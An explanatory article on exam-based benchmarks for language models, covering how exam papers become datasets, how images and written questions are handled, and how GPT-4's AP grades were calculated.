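# Exam-based benchmarks for language models: how subject scores are produced and what they can show

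## What is an exam-based benchmark, and what are its scores used for?

An exam-based benchmark is a fixed set of questions from exams written for people, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use it to test language models, usually reporting a score for each subject. The questions come from school-leaving exams, university entrance exams and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams that American high-school students take for college credit. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and newspapers run their own tests when a national exam is held. A reader who sees "5 in AP Biology" will probably interpret it as an admissions office would interpret a student's result. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about how far that interpretation is justified.

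A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes this stage as pre-training and says that further training on human feedback then adjusted GPT-4's behaviour. To answer an exam question, the program takes in the question's text and produces an answer one token at a time.

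A benchmark is a standard test for language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and split each into a task and a metric, which together stand in for a phenomenon that nobody can observe directly. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. In an exam-based benchmark, the exam paper provides the task, the mark scheme provides the metric, and the phenomenon is whatever the evaluator names, such as "knowledge of chemistry". Of the benchmarks in the review, 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing material.

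An item is one scored question or sub-question. Candidates answer a multiple-choice item by picking from printed options. They answer a free-response item by writing their own answer, working or essay, which a marker judges against a rubric, a written guide to what earns marks. Accuracy is the share of items, or of available marks, that a model gets right. Many exams also combine weighted section scores into a composite score, which determines a grade on the exam's own scale. A result's percentile is the percentage of a stated group of human candidates who scored below it.

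### The main exams

AP exams follow college-level courses, with one exam per subject. According to College Board's *About AP Scores*, a computer scores most multiple-choice sections, professors and experienced teachers mark the free-response sections each June, and the composite score is converted to a grade from 1 to 5. Many American colleges give credit for a 3 or above. College Board also runs the SAT, a general admissions test with no separate papers for subjects such as biology or history. According to College Board's outline, the SAT has a Reading and Writing section, made up of short passages with one multiple-choice question each, followed by a Math section.

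China's gaokao is the main route into the country's universities. CGTN (2026) put registrations for June 2026 at 12.9 million, with papers spread over two to four days depending on the region. Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT, or Suneung) takes a single day in November and relies heavily on multiple choice. IANS's *South Korea* (2026) reported that 551,864 people applied for the 2026 sitting. Brazil's national exam, the ENEM, has 180 multiple-choice items and an essay, and some universities set their own entrance papers. In Greece, candidates for university sit the Panhellenic exams at the end of upper secondary school. They take four subjects tied to the field they hope to study and write out most of their answers.

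These formats affect how an evaluator scores the answers. A script can score a CSAT paper in seconds, whereas a Greek history paper needs a marker.

### Why evaluators use them

Exam questions are already written, sorted by subject and level, and supplied with an official answer key, and hundreds of thousands of people may have taken the same exam. Clark and Etzioni (2016), in *My Computer Is an Honor Student*, made the fullest early case for using exams as benchmarks. They argued that standardized tests are accessible, easy to understand and clearly measurable. The questions also range from simple look-up to those that require an understanding of how the world works, so weak systems can answer some of them and strong systems still have room to improve. They insisted that the machine take the questions exactly as written, since rewording would let a researcher quietly remove the difficulty.

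The human results are less complete than they appear. For example, Japan's testing authority published only the average marks for its national admissions test, not their distribution, so the first Japanese team to have a machine attempt the exam used a prep school's mock papers instead.

### Two projects before the chatbots

That team belonged to the Todai Robot Project, which Japan's National Institute of Informatics started in 2011. "Todai" is the short name of the University of Tokyo, and the "robot" was software that used different methods for different subjects. The institute's *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* gives the project's targets as high marks on the national test by 2016 and a pass in the university's own exam in 2021.

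Arai and Matsuzaki (2014), in *The impact of A.I. on education*, reported a trial on mock papers that more than five thousand students had also taken. Annotators had first marked up the structure of each paper for the software. The system scored 387 of 900 points against a student average of 459.5, but the subjects varied widely:

| Subject | System's mark | Student average | T-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
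| English | 52 / 200 | 88.3 | 41.0 |
| Japanese | 62 / 150 | 72.2 | 45.9 |
| Japanese history | 56 / 100 | 45.6 | 56.1 |
| Mathematics IA | 57 / 100 | 52.0 | 51.9 |
| Mathematics IIB | 41 / 100 | 47.6 | 47.2 |
| Physics | 39 / 100 | 42.0 | 48.3 |
| World history | 58 / 100 | 46.6 | 55.2 |

The T-score, or deviation value, is the usual Japanese way of placing a candidate among the others. For a mark $x$ on a paper with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ (a measure of how widely the marks spread), it is

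$$T = 50 + 10 \cdot \frac{x - m}{s}$$

so 50 is average and each standard deviation is worth ten points. In world history the system stood 11.4 marks above the mean and got a T-score of 55.2, which implies a standard deviation of about 22 marks. The mathematics IA mark was only one lower, but it earned 51.9, because students did better on that paper.

By November 2016 the mathematics software had scored 80 out of 120 on a mock of the University of Tokyo's written paper, a deviation value of 76.2, with no human help after someone had typed in the questions. Fujitsu (2016), a partner in the project, announced the result on the same day that the team gave up on getting into the university. Noriko Arai, who led the project, told reporters that AI was poor at questions that require a broad grasp of meaning (The Japan Times, 2016). Work on single subjects continued, and in 2019 a group using neural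 language models scored 185 out of 200 on the national test's English paper, the subject in which the project had once done worst.

General-purpose chatbots later reached the target without subject-specific engineering. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that a ChatGPT model scored 503 of 550 on the 2026 science-stream papers, fifty points above the best human entrant. Its performance was again uneven, which the total does not show. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams* reports 90% for English but only 25% for essay-style questions in subjects such as world history.

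The American counterpart was Aristo, which the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle built to answer the science questions in New York State's Regents exams. It combined eight solvers. One searched a body of text for a sentence that matched the question plus one of the options, and others reasoned over stored facts. Solvers that used early language models came to outperform the others. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported that Aristo scored 91.6% on Grade 8 science, where the best system of 2016 had scored 59.3%.

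That figure covers multiple-choice items without diagrams, which make up roughly a quarter of the Grade 8 exam. The team also tested Aristo on exam papers from 2017 to 2019, which were outside its data, and it averaged 93.3% for Grade 8. A version trained on the answer options without the questions scored 38% across all the test sets, compared with 25% for guessing, so the wording of the options revealed little about the correct answers. The team thought Aristo probably did not answer questions the way a person would.

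### What people do with subject scores

Exam results became a standard part of model launches with GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 report on the model put a long table of simulated exam results, from AP Art History to the American bar exam, before its table of ordinary machine-learning benchmarks. Exam results are attractive because many people know what a bar exam is, while few outside the field know what 95% on the HellaSwag benchmark means.

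People also use exam scores to rank models. After the November 2026 CSAT, the ZDNet Korea article *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* (이, 2026) reported that the latest OpenAI and Google models had scored 450 out of 450, while the best Korean model, LG's K-Exaone 2.5, was more than 35 points behind. These scores place K-Exaone 2.5 below the other two models but cannot rank those two against each other, because both got full marks.

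National exams also offer a way to test models in languages other than English. The alternative is to translate an English benchmark, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. It machine-translated MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and reported that in 24 of 26 languages the model beat the best earlier English results. However, some of the translated questions still have American content. A national exam follows the country's own syllabus and usually includes a test of the language itself. Kyodo News reported in *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* that ChatGPT averaged 97% over 15 subjects on Japan's 2026 national test and did worst in Japanese, at 90%.

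Schools and ministries worry instead about how vulnerable an exam is to candidates who use AI. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026), published the day after the 2026 CSAT, describes a reporter's trial in which Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 English reading and mathematics items correctly, by its own estimate in under five minutes. The free version of ChatGPT answered all 28 reading items correctly but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. The models had different settings and tools, so the trial was not a controlled comparison. President Lee Jae Myung called for an overhaul of national testing that Friday. *AI cheating puts Korea's decades-old exam system under scrutiny* (Jung, 2026) describes the proposals for written answers that followed and educators' doubts that essays would stop AI cheating. Within the week, Seoul's education superintendent was questioning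 whether the CSAT could stay viable for more than another year or two, according to *AI could shorten CSAT's lifespan* (Jung, 2026).

### What a score can support

In the Korean trial, the score of 74 out of 74 comes close to proving that a candidate with a hidden camera could obtain right answers, regardless of how the model found them. Using the same score to show that the model understands mathematics would require much more evidence. Validity is therefore a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test alone. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the ability it is said to measure. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

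For human candidates, exam boards gather that evidence themselves. College Board's *Score Setting and Scoring* describes how college instructors give AP exams to their students so that researchers can compare exam scores with course grades. Annual follow-up studies find that AP students with a 3 or higher do better in later courses than students who took the college's own introductory class. Because all of this evidence comes from people, it supports reading a student's 5 as "ready for the next course" but doesn't show what a language model's 5 means.

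Davis (2014), in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, argued that an exam score does not show the same thing about a machine as it does about a student. Examiners ask about what people find hard and leave out what everyone knows, for instance that you can't see with your eyes closed. A student who answers the hard questions correctly usually has this common knowledge too, but a machine may not. One of his examples is a Regents question that lists noon temperatures of 42, 45, 48 and 51 on successive Wednesdays in March and asks for the next. The expected answer is 54, which a program can produce with only a rule for continuing number sequences, without knowing anything about weather.

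Clark and Etzioni replied that many items need common sense indirectly. One item asks which property a student can identify by feeling smooth objects inside a bag without looking. To answer "shape", a person has to know what touch and sight each detect. They are right about how a person would solve the item, but this doesn't establish that a program has to solve it the same way. For example, 장 (2026), in *지문없이 문제만 보여줬는데도…AI, 수능 문제 다 맞혀냈다*, reported a small Korean experiment in which an AI got four out of four CSAT literature items right without seeing the text they were about. The exam was a year old by then, so the model may also have seen it in training.

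Between a mark and the conclusion people usually want from it lie four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The model earned these marks on this paper.
2. The model commands the syllabus, so it would do about as well on other questions from the same course.
3. The model understands the subject.
4. The model can do work that needs the subject.

Even the claim about marks needs checking, because an evaluator may have left out questions with diagrams, as Aristo's builders did, or marked the essays generously. The claim that a model commands the syllabus also requires that it had not already seen the questions and that the questions represent the course fairly. The best safeguard against prior exposure is an exam paper first made public after the model's training. On fair representation, Bean and colleagues point out that the setters of a calculator-free mathematics exam choose numbers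 that keep the arithmetic easy, so success there would not predict success with larger numbers. Davis's objection applies to the claim about understanding, and more exam papers of the same kind will not answer it, because they all leave out the same things. The claim about work needs evidence from the work itself. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4, it described the model as human-level on various professional and academic benchmarks but "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

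## How is a school exam turned into a benchmark?

To test a model on a school exam, researchers must turn the printed paper into a file that pairs each question with its correct answer. They find the papers and answer keys, extract the text, handle formulas and pictures, split the paper into questions, label them, and decide which to keep and which to publish. They lose some of the exam in this process, and not always the same parts, so two benchmarks can both report a physics score but cover different material.

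*AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) includes only questions whose answers a script can check. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents GAOKAO-Bench, which uses China's national papers from 2010 to 2022 and keeps the written questions too. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) draws on five Brazilian entrance exams. *Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) presents two Greek sets, Pan-Ex from the Panhellenic exams and Prot-Ex from the entrance exams for the country's Model and Experimental schools. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the oldest of these benchmarks, which draws partly on exam practice questions.

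| Benchmark | Builders | Questions | Formats | Pictures | Held back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGIEval | Zhong and colleagues | 8,062 in 20 tasks | Multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank | Questions removed | None |
| GAOKAO-Bench | Zhang and colleagues | 2,811 | 1,781 multiple choice, 1,030 free response | Questions removed | None |
| Alvorada-Bench | Godoy | 4,515 | Multiple choice | Questions removed | None |
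| Pan-Ex | Kyriazi and colleagues | 1,540 | 454 closed, 1,086 open | Described in words | 222 from 2026 |
| Prot-Ex | Kyriazi and colleagues | 1,766 | 1,484 closed, 282 open | Described in words | 64 from 2019 |
| MMLU | Hendrycks and colleagues | 15,908 in 57 subjects | Multiple choice | Text only | None |

### Papers and answer keys

What a benchmark builder can use depends on what the exam authority publishes. Taiwan's exams are easy to use because its Ministry of Examination releases every civil-service, licensing and technician exam paper as open data with the official answer key. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) extracted 255,854 questions from fifteen years of these papers.

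The Greek builders had less to work with. The solutions in Pan-Ex come from OEFE, a federation of private tutors, so the "correct" answer to a Panhellenic question is a tutor's answer and not the exam board's. For Prot-Ex, the 2015 files were missing or corrupted, and nobody had posted solutions for high-school Greek in 2014 or for Greek and mathematics in 2018. Greek Language essays have no official answers at all, and Kyriazi and colleagues left them out of the main benchmarks for that reason. (Their list of limitations mentions the missing essays only for Prot-Ex, so it is less clear how much Pan-Ex lost.)

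Zhong and colleagues collected AGIEval's gaokao and SAT questions themselves. These make up 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks and 2,506 of its 8,062 questions. The other tasks, which cover law, logic, algebra problems and competition mathematics, came from existing datasets. Zhong and colleagues cut three of these tasks, two in Chinese law and one in competition mathematics, to 1,000 questions each.

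MMLU follows real exams even more loosely. Students copied its questions by hand from free websites, including practice material for American graduate and medical exams, questions written for undergraduate courses, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the High School Psychology questions as "like those from" AP Psychology exams. A score on these questions doesn't correspond to any particular exam paper and can't be converted to an AP grade from 1 to 5. Zhong and colleagues complained that MMLU lacks explicit details of its sources. In its favour, every MMLU subject has at least 100 test questions, more than most exams for people. Each subject also has five further questions that serve as solved examples in a few-shot prompt, which shows a model some worked answers before the question it has to answer.

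### From page to item

A PDF records where each character goes on the page but doesn't mark where a question begins. Godoy's software searched the extracted text for consecutive question numbers followed by options A to E (A to D for the University of Campinas), cut the text at those points, and matched each piece to the official key. Zhang and colleagues combined scripts with manual annotation and stored the results as JSON, a text format with named fields. The sample entry on the project's page, *GAOKAO-Bench*, has fields for the year (2022), the paper (national paper A), the marks (5), the question, a worked solution and the standard answer (C).

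Converting an exam into a benchmark can match answers to the wrong questions. Taiwan's official answer keys are laid out as grids, and software that extracts their text does not necessarily return the cells in question order. If the alignment slips by one cell, every question gets its neighbour's answer, but the number of questions and the mix of As, Bs, Cs and Ds barely change. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* caught this error only by checking individual questions against knowledge of the subject. It now pairs answers with questions by their coordinates on the page and rejects any exam paper it cannot parse with confidence.

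Recent benchmark builders have automated more of the conversion but still check it by eye. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), which uses Chinese school papers, rendered the converted text as a web page and compared it with the original. *JFinBench* (2026), which covers Japanese finance certificates, used a coding agent to write new conversion code for each exam. People then checked all 321 examples, which took about two hours per exam.

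Builders also differ in what they count as a question. GAOKAO-Bench has 124 English reading entries, each a passage with several questions, whereas the Greek sets give sub-questions, such as A1.β.1 of the 2020 Ancient Greek paper, their own identifiers. The totals in the table above are therefore not strictly comparable.

### Formulas

Most builders write formulas in LaTeX, a notation that spells out mathematics in ordinary characters. The GAOKAO-Bench sample shows why this matters. It gives the complex number $z = -1 + \sqrt{3}\,i$ and asks for

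$$\frac{z}{z\bar{z} - 1}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is $z$ with the sign of its imaginary part reversed. Since $z\bar{z} = 1 + 3 = 4$, the answer is $-\frac{1}{3} + \frac{\sqrt{3}}{3}i$. Suppose the conversion had dropped the root signs. Then $z$ would be $-1 + 3i$, $z\bar{z}$ would be 10, and the value would be $-\frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{3}i$, which is not among the options. A model that handled the algebra perfectly would have nothing right to choose, and the evaluator would record a weakness in mathematics.

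Zhong and colleagues had experts check the formulas in every question and answer. NFKC, a standard way of normalising text, can corrupt formulas by turning x² into x2. The Taiwanese team chose a milder standard because the exam papers rely on distinctions that NFKC would have removed.

### Following one diagram

The 2022 Panhellenic physics paper includes a drawing of two identical springs hanging from a ceiling. The left one hangs free, and the right one carries a block of mass $m$. A dotted line marks the spring's natural length, and a lower one marks where the block rests in equilibrium. A candidate can see that the gap between the lines is the distance $d$ the weight has stretched the spring, and can write $kd = mg$, where $k$ is the spring's stiffness and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity.

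For Pan-Ex, Kyriazi and colleagues stored the question's wording, any options, the tutors' solution, the marks and a link to the drawing in separate fields. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then described the drawing and transcribed its printed text (here only "Figure 1"), and the researchers checked the result by hand. The four models in their study received this description instead of the drawing. A script marks multiple-choice answers by comparing the model's letter with the key, and another language model marks explanations.

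The description mentions both springs, the block and both dotted lines, so a model can still work out the stretch. It also explains the Greek abbreviations beside the lines and states which line belongs to which situation, which candidates had to figure out for themselves. The item still tests mechanics, but not the ability to read a diagram.

Other drawings lose more when they are described in text. A 2025 Prot-Ex mathematics item shows a stepped pyramid of cubes, and its description lists the layers as 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7. To count the cubes from the drawing, a pupil would have to work out how far each layer extends beneath the one above. With the description, the answer is the sum $1 + 9 + 25 + 49 = 84$, which requires no spatial reasoning.

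The rules of AGIEval, GAOKAO-Bench and Alvorada-Bench would have excluded both questions. Zhong and colleagues, who built AGIEval, explained that the models they could use at the time accepted only text. For Alvorada-Bench, in 2025, Godoy had a language model read the questions in batches and flag any that needed a graph, diagram, map or geometric figure.

A benchmark can also keep the picture. The *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) cropped each primary-school question out of its PDF, figure and options together, and gave models the image in black and white as printed, with no sharpening. Under this method, the spring question would still test diagram reading, but a wrong answer could come from misreading the drawing or from bad physics, and the score would not show which.

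How a benchmark handles images can change a subject score by a lot. In *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams*, Pires and colleagues (2023) gave a version of GPT-4 the mathematics questions from the 2023 ENEM. It scored 54.55% without the images, 65.91% with them and 75.00% with written captions instead. These percentages are consistent with a set of 44 questions, which would mean that images added five correct answers and captions added nine. On the 2022 exam, the model scored 61.36% with either images or captions, so captions did not help more than images every year. The three scores for 2023 come from one model and one exam, and a current model would probably read the images better.

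*BLUEX Revisited* (2025) used automatic captions to bring picture questions back into a text benchmark of Brazilian entrance exams. Its successor, *BLUEX v2* (2026), uses captions from a model that is given the exam question along with the image. These captions are more likely to include the detail needed to answer the question, but also more likely to give away part of the answer.

### Labels and withheld papers

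A gaokao physics paper covers a single subject, but questions from broader exams have to be sorted into subjects. Godoy sorted the Brazilian questions into four areas of the national curriculum, so "Languages" mixes Portuguese with English and Spanish, and "Natural Sciences" mixes physics, chemistry and biology. *BLUEX v2* used Sabiá-4, a language model strong in Portuguese, to assign each question to one of nine subjects, while *LiveK12Bench* used a classifier trained on topics from the official syllabus. When such a model mislabels a question, the scores for two subjects change slightly.

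Benchmarks also differ in how they label question formats. Zhong and colleagues treat fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions as objective and keep them, while Zhang and colleagues class the same type as subjective, meaning that it needs human marking. The Greek benchmark has a separate "structured" category for answers of a word or short phrase. A script strips the formatting from these answers and compares them with the key.

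The last decision is what to publish. Kyriazi and colleagues kept the 2026 papers out of the public version of Pan-Ex and the 2019 papers out of Prot-Ex to stop later models from training on them. But the exam authorities had already published the originals, so this hides only the versions that pair questions with answers. The withheld part of Prot-Ex is also small and uneven, with 40 items in Greek Language, 24 in mathematics, and none in physics or religious studies. The *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* team released no question images or answer keys, but offered to work with developers who want a model tested.

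### What selection does to a subject score

Zhang and colleagues kept both the multiple-choice and the written questions, and they list how many marks each part carries on the gaokao. Their figures show how much of each subject a multiple-choice benchmark could cover at best:

| Gaokao subject | Multiple-choice marks | Written marks | Multiple-choice share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 105 | 45 | 70% |
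| Chemistry, politics, history (each) | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Mathematics | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Physics | 44 | 66 | 40% |
| Geography | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Chinese | 45 | 105 | 30% |
| Biology | 27 | 63 | 30% |

AGIEval's physics task covers the part of the physics exam that carries about 40% of the marks, excluding every question with a picture. Its English task covers far more of the English exam, yet the two scores appear side by side in the same results table as if they were comparable.

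How much this distorts a score depends on the model. Let $K$ be the share of marks on the questions a builder keeps, $r_k$ the proportion of those marks that the model earns, and $r_d$ the proportion it would earn on the dropped questions. The benchmark reports $r_k$, while the full paper would give $K r_k + (1-K) r_d$. The difference is

$$(1 - K)(r_k - r_d)$$

so dropping questions does no harm if the model finds them no harder or easier than the rest. An early GPT-4 provides an example of each case. According to *GAOKAO-Bench*, it earned 53.7% on multiple-choice questions in science-stream mathematics and 24.1% on written ones, and with $K = 0.4$ a multiple-choice score overstates its result by about 18 points. In physics the two rates were 55.5% and 56.7%, and leaving out the written questions would have changed the score by less than one point. A reader who sees only the multiple-choice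 score can't tell which case applies.

Even this check is impossible for picture questions, because the builders removed them before any model had answered them. GAOKAO-Bench has 124 multiple-choice questions in chemistry but only nine written ones from thirteen years of papers, presumably because most written chemistry questions come with a diagram. To get a subject total, Zhang and colleagues weight the two parts by their marks in the real exam. The nine written questions therefore determine half of the chemistry score, and each is worth about 5.6 marks out of 100, against 0.4 for a multiple-choice question. This weighting keeps the exam's balance between the two parts, but the score still leaves out the removed questions.

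Language exams lose their essays when they are turned into benchmarks. The question types that Zhang and colleagues list for Chinese include classical texts, poetry, modern prose, dictation of famous lines and language exercises, but no composition, so these apparently stand in for all 105 written marks. In the public part of Prot-Ex, 735 of the 853 Greek Language items are closed, meaning the candidate picks from given options or marks a statement true or false. The open items include replacing an underlined word with a synonym. A high score on this set is evidence of vocabulary, grammar and comprehension, but not of the ability to write a page of good Greek, which is much of what a teacher would mean by being good at the subject.

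The Brazilian set loses questions in both ways. The ENEM papers from 2010 to 2024 contained at least 2,700 multiple-choice questions, at 180 a year. Godoy's set contains 1,629 of them and leaves out roughly two in five, many presumably because they needed a picture. It also omits the ENEM essay. Mathematics makes up only 16.8% of the whole benchmark, although two of its five exams select students for engineering institutes. The ban on geometric figures probably explains part of this low share. *BLUEX v2* includes the kind of question Godoy left out, with 919 open-ended sub-questions from the entrance exams of Campinas and São Paulo, two of the universities in Alvorada-Bench. A model could therefore have two quite different "Campinas" scores, both based on real exam papers.

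The selection of questions also determines how much each one counts. Pan-Ex has a field for the marks each question carries, but the published scores for closed questions give every item equal weight. Averages across subjects are also weighted by number of items, so Greek Language makes up just over half of the overall closed-question score in Prot-Ex. When few items remain in a subject, one answer can noticeably change its score. The public part of Pan-Ex has 30 closed items in Greek Language, five for each year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Prot-Ex physics has nine items in all, each worth 11 percentage points, and Kyriazi and colleagues warn readers to treat that score with caution.

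## How were GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers converted into exam grades?

The GPT-4 report of March 2023 lists a grade from 1 to 5 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on fifteen AP exams. OpenAI produced these grades itself, without an exam board. It collected questions from past papers and practice books, ran the multiple-choice and written sections separately, arranged the marking, and used a study website's calculators to convert the marks into grades. An appendix describes the procedure and includes a table of GPT-4's percentage for each section, so a reader can redo most of the arithmetic for GPT-4, but the report has no such table for GPT-3.5.

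### Choosing the papers

OpenAI took the multiple-choice sections either from the most recent publicly available official exams or from practice exams in 2022–2023 study books it had bought. Practice exams imitate the official ones, but the book's author decides how hard the questions are. The written questions for every AP subject came from the official 2022 exams. An AP grade in the report can therefore be based on a publisher's multiple-choice section and College Board's written questions, which no student took together as one exam.

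For most multiple-choice sections, the team found two exams. They adjusted their method on the tuning exam, then ran the held-out exam once for the final score. This guards against a common way of inflating results, which is to try ten prompts on one exam and report the best score. That score is partly due to luck, which won't carry over to a new exam.

The team had no tuning exam for the USA Biology Olympiad semifinal or for a set of medical self-assessment questions, so they used the method they had chosen for AP Biology. They also found that a bug had limited the length of responses on two mathematics competitions, the AMC 10 and AMC 12, so they fixed it and reran the held-out exams.

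### Getting a letter out of the model

Each multiple-choice question came after a few-shot prompt. The sample prompt in the appendix, for AP Art History, has five solved questions, each with the options, a paragraph of explanation, and a closing line with the correct letter. The model then has to write its own explanation for the new question, using up to 512 tokens, before it gives a letter.

Because the explanation comes before the letter, the model can use any reasoning it has written when it chooses its answer. OpenAI calls the sample explanations "gold standard", although the first one describes a lithograph by Honoré Daumier as a painting. The examples probably did more to show the model the form of an answer than to teach it art history.

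The explanations were not fully repeatable, because the software drew each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. If the model assigns token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the probability of choosing it at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The team used a temperature of 0.3 for multiple-choice explanations and 0.6 for written answers. Lower temperatures make the software favor higher-scoring tokens more strongly. If one token's raw score is 1 higher than another's, the software is 2.7 times as likely to choose it at a temperature of 1, 5.3 times as likely at 0.6, and 28 times as likely at 0.3. At 0, it always takes the top token.

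OpenAI extracted the model's letter choice in two ways. In most runs, it took the letter directly from the model's explanation. In the others, it fed the explanation back to the model and had it choose a letter at temperature 0. All the GPT-3.5 runs used this extra step, as did some GPT-4 runs, including AP Biology, Chemistry and Environmental Science without images. OpenAI attributed the difference to "code mismatches detected post-evaluation" and believed that the effect was minimal. That is plausible, since an explanation usually gives one clear answer. The two methods could differ when an explanation was cut off by the token limit or supported more than one option, and the report includes no rerun to show how often this happened.

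### Pictures and written answers

GPT-3.5 accepted only text. When a multiple-choice question had a picture, the team inserted the tag "IMAGE:" and a meaningless filename. In AP Statistics, a common response was that the question could not be answered without the graph. The team regarded the resulting scores as a lower bound on what a text-only model could do. They ran GPT-4 with and without the pictures, and the run without them is the fairer comparison with GPT-3.5.

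No model saw images in the written sections. The team transcribed every diagram into words, "as objectively as possible", so that each GPT-4 answer needed marking only once and could count towards its grades both with and without images. Any difference between those two grades on an AP exam therefore comes entirely from the multiple-choice section. As with the drawing of springs in the Greek physics paper, a description gives the model some of the information it would otherwise have to read from the diagram.

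Expert marking is slow, so the team did not tune the prompts for written questions and ran each question once. For formal essays, they first showed the model a high-scoring essay from the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, to discourage short replies. Outside contractors marked the model's essays. Markers followed the official rubrics for other written answers, such as calculus solutions, but the report does not identify these markers.

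On exams with both multiple-choice and written sections, GPT-4's grade combined answers from two snapshots, or saved versions, of the model. The multiple-choice answers came from a snapshot dated March 1, 2023, and the written answers came from an unfinished one dated February 23. For GPT-3.5, a single standard ChatGPT snapshot answered both sections.

### From section marks to a grade

If multiple choice has weight $w$, and a candidate earns a share $m$ of the multiple-choice marks and $f$ of the written marks, the AP composite score is

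$$C = w\,m + (1-w)\,f$$

The weights differ by subject. College Board's *Clarifications and Exam Updates for 2026-27* gives each section of Calculus BC, the more advanced of the two AP calculus courses, 50%, and College Board (2021) gave the same figure for multiple choice two years before GPT-4. In English Literature, multiple choice counts for 45% and the three essays for 55%, according to College Board's *New for 2024-25*. College Board's *Clarifications for 2026-27* gives Environmental Science a split of 60% and 40%. Applying these weights to the section percentages that OpenAI published for GPT-4 gives:

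| AP exam | Multiple choice | Written | Weights | Composite | Reported grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculus BC | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 50.0% | 50 / 50 | 52.8% | 4 |
| English Literature | 72.7% (40 of 55) | 38.9% | 45 / 55 | 54.1% | 2 |
| Environmental Science | 71.3% (57 of 80) | 70.0% | 60 / 40 | 70.8% | 5 |

The written section of the Calculus BC exam has six questions worth nine points each, 54 in all. The multiple-choice section counts as much as the written section, so its 45 questions are also worth 54 points in total, or 1.2 each. GPT-4 answered 25 of these correctly, for 30 points, and earned 27 points for its written answers. Its total was 57 out of 108, or 52.8%.

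The team got the cut scores, the lowest composites that earn each grade, from calculators on a public study site. They described the calculators as based on point values from the official 2019–2020 scoring guidelines. The site's current *AP® Calculus BC Score Calculator* also uses a 108-point scale. Its makers call the grade boundaries a "projected curve" because College Board has not released a scoring worksheet for the current exam. They built the curve from the section weights and the points for each question, which are enough to calculate a composite but not to determine the lowest composite that earns a 4.

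### Why 53% can earn a 4 and 54% a 2

GPT-4's composite was slightly higher in English Literature than in Calculus BC, but its grade was two steps lower because College Board sets cut scores separately for each subject, aiming to match grades in the equivalent college course. A 5 corresponds to an A or A+, and a 4 to a B, B+ or A-. Under the older method, as College Board describes it, a panel of 15 faculty and teachers judged how many questions a student at each level would answer correctly, and those numbers became the cut scores. College Board's *Implementation of Evidence-Based Standard Setting for Advanced Placement Exams* (2024) describes a newer process that usually involves at least 100 college instructors per subject. They estimate what percentage of the points their A and B students would earn on the exam, and College Board's staff weigh these estimates with other data to choose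 the cut scores.

A hard paper therefore has low cut scores. The average marks in College Board's *AP® Calculus BC Scoring Statistics* (2019) add up to 23.8 of the 54 written points, or 44%. GPT-4 scored 27 points, or 50%, on the 2022 questions. The comparison is loose because the exams are from different years, but half marks in this section is clearly a respectable result.

For the same reason, the same grade can correspond to very different accuracy. GPT-4 got a 5 in Psychology with 95.0% on multiple choice and 85.7% on the written section. A weighted average lies between its two parts, so GPT-4's Psychology composite was at least 85.7%, about 15 points above the composite that earned it a 5 in Environmental Science. A later model that scored 95% in Environmental Science would also get a 5.

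In the same report, the team converted GRE accuracy to a score by multiplying it by 40 and adding 130, so GPT-4's 82.5% on the quantitative section became 163. Readers can reverse that formula to recover the accuracy, whereas an AP grade gives only a range of possible accuracies, which differs by subject.

### The English Literature grade

GPT-4's 2 in English Literature probably reflects an outdated standard. GPT-4 answered the essay questions from May 2022, when College Board began grading this exam more generously. Feng, Wyatt and Ewing (2025), in *Validity Evidence for AP® English Literature Following Score Changes in May 2022*, explain that a new standard-setting process had found that more students were working at the level that earns college credit. (The summary in College Board's *Key EBSS Findings* instead describes the 2022 process as panel-based, with nine professors, and dates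 the evidence-based process to 2025.) The share of candidates earning a 3 or higher rose from 44% in 2021 (College Board, *AP English Literature and Composition*, 2021) to 77.9% in 2022 (The Washington Times, 2024).

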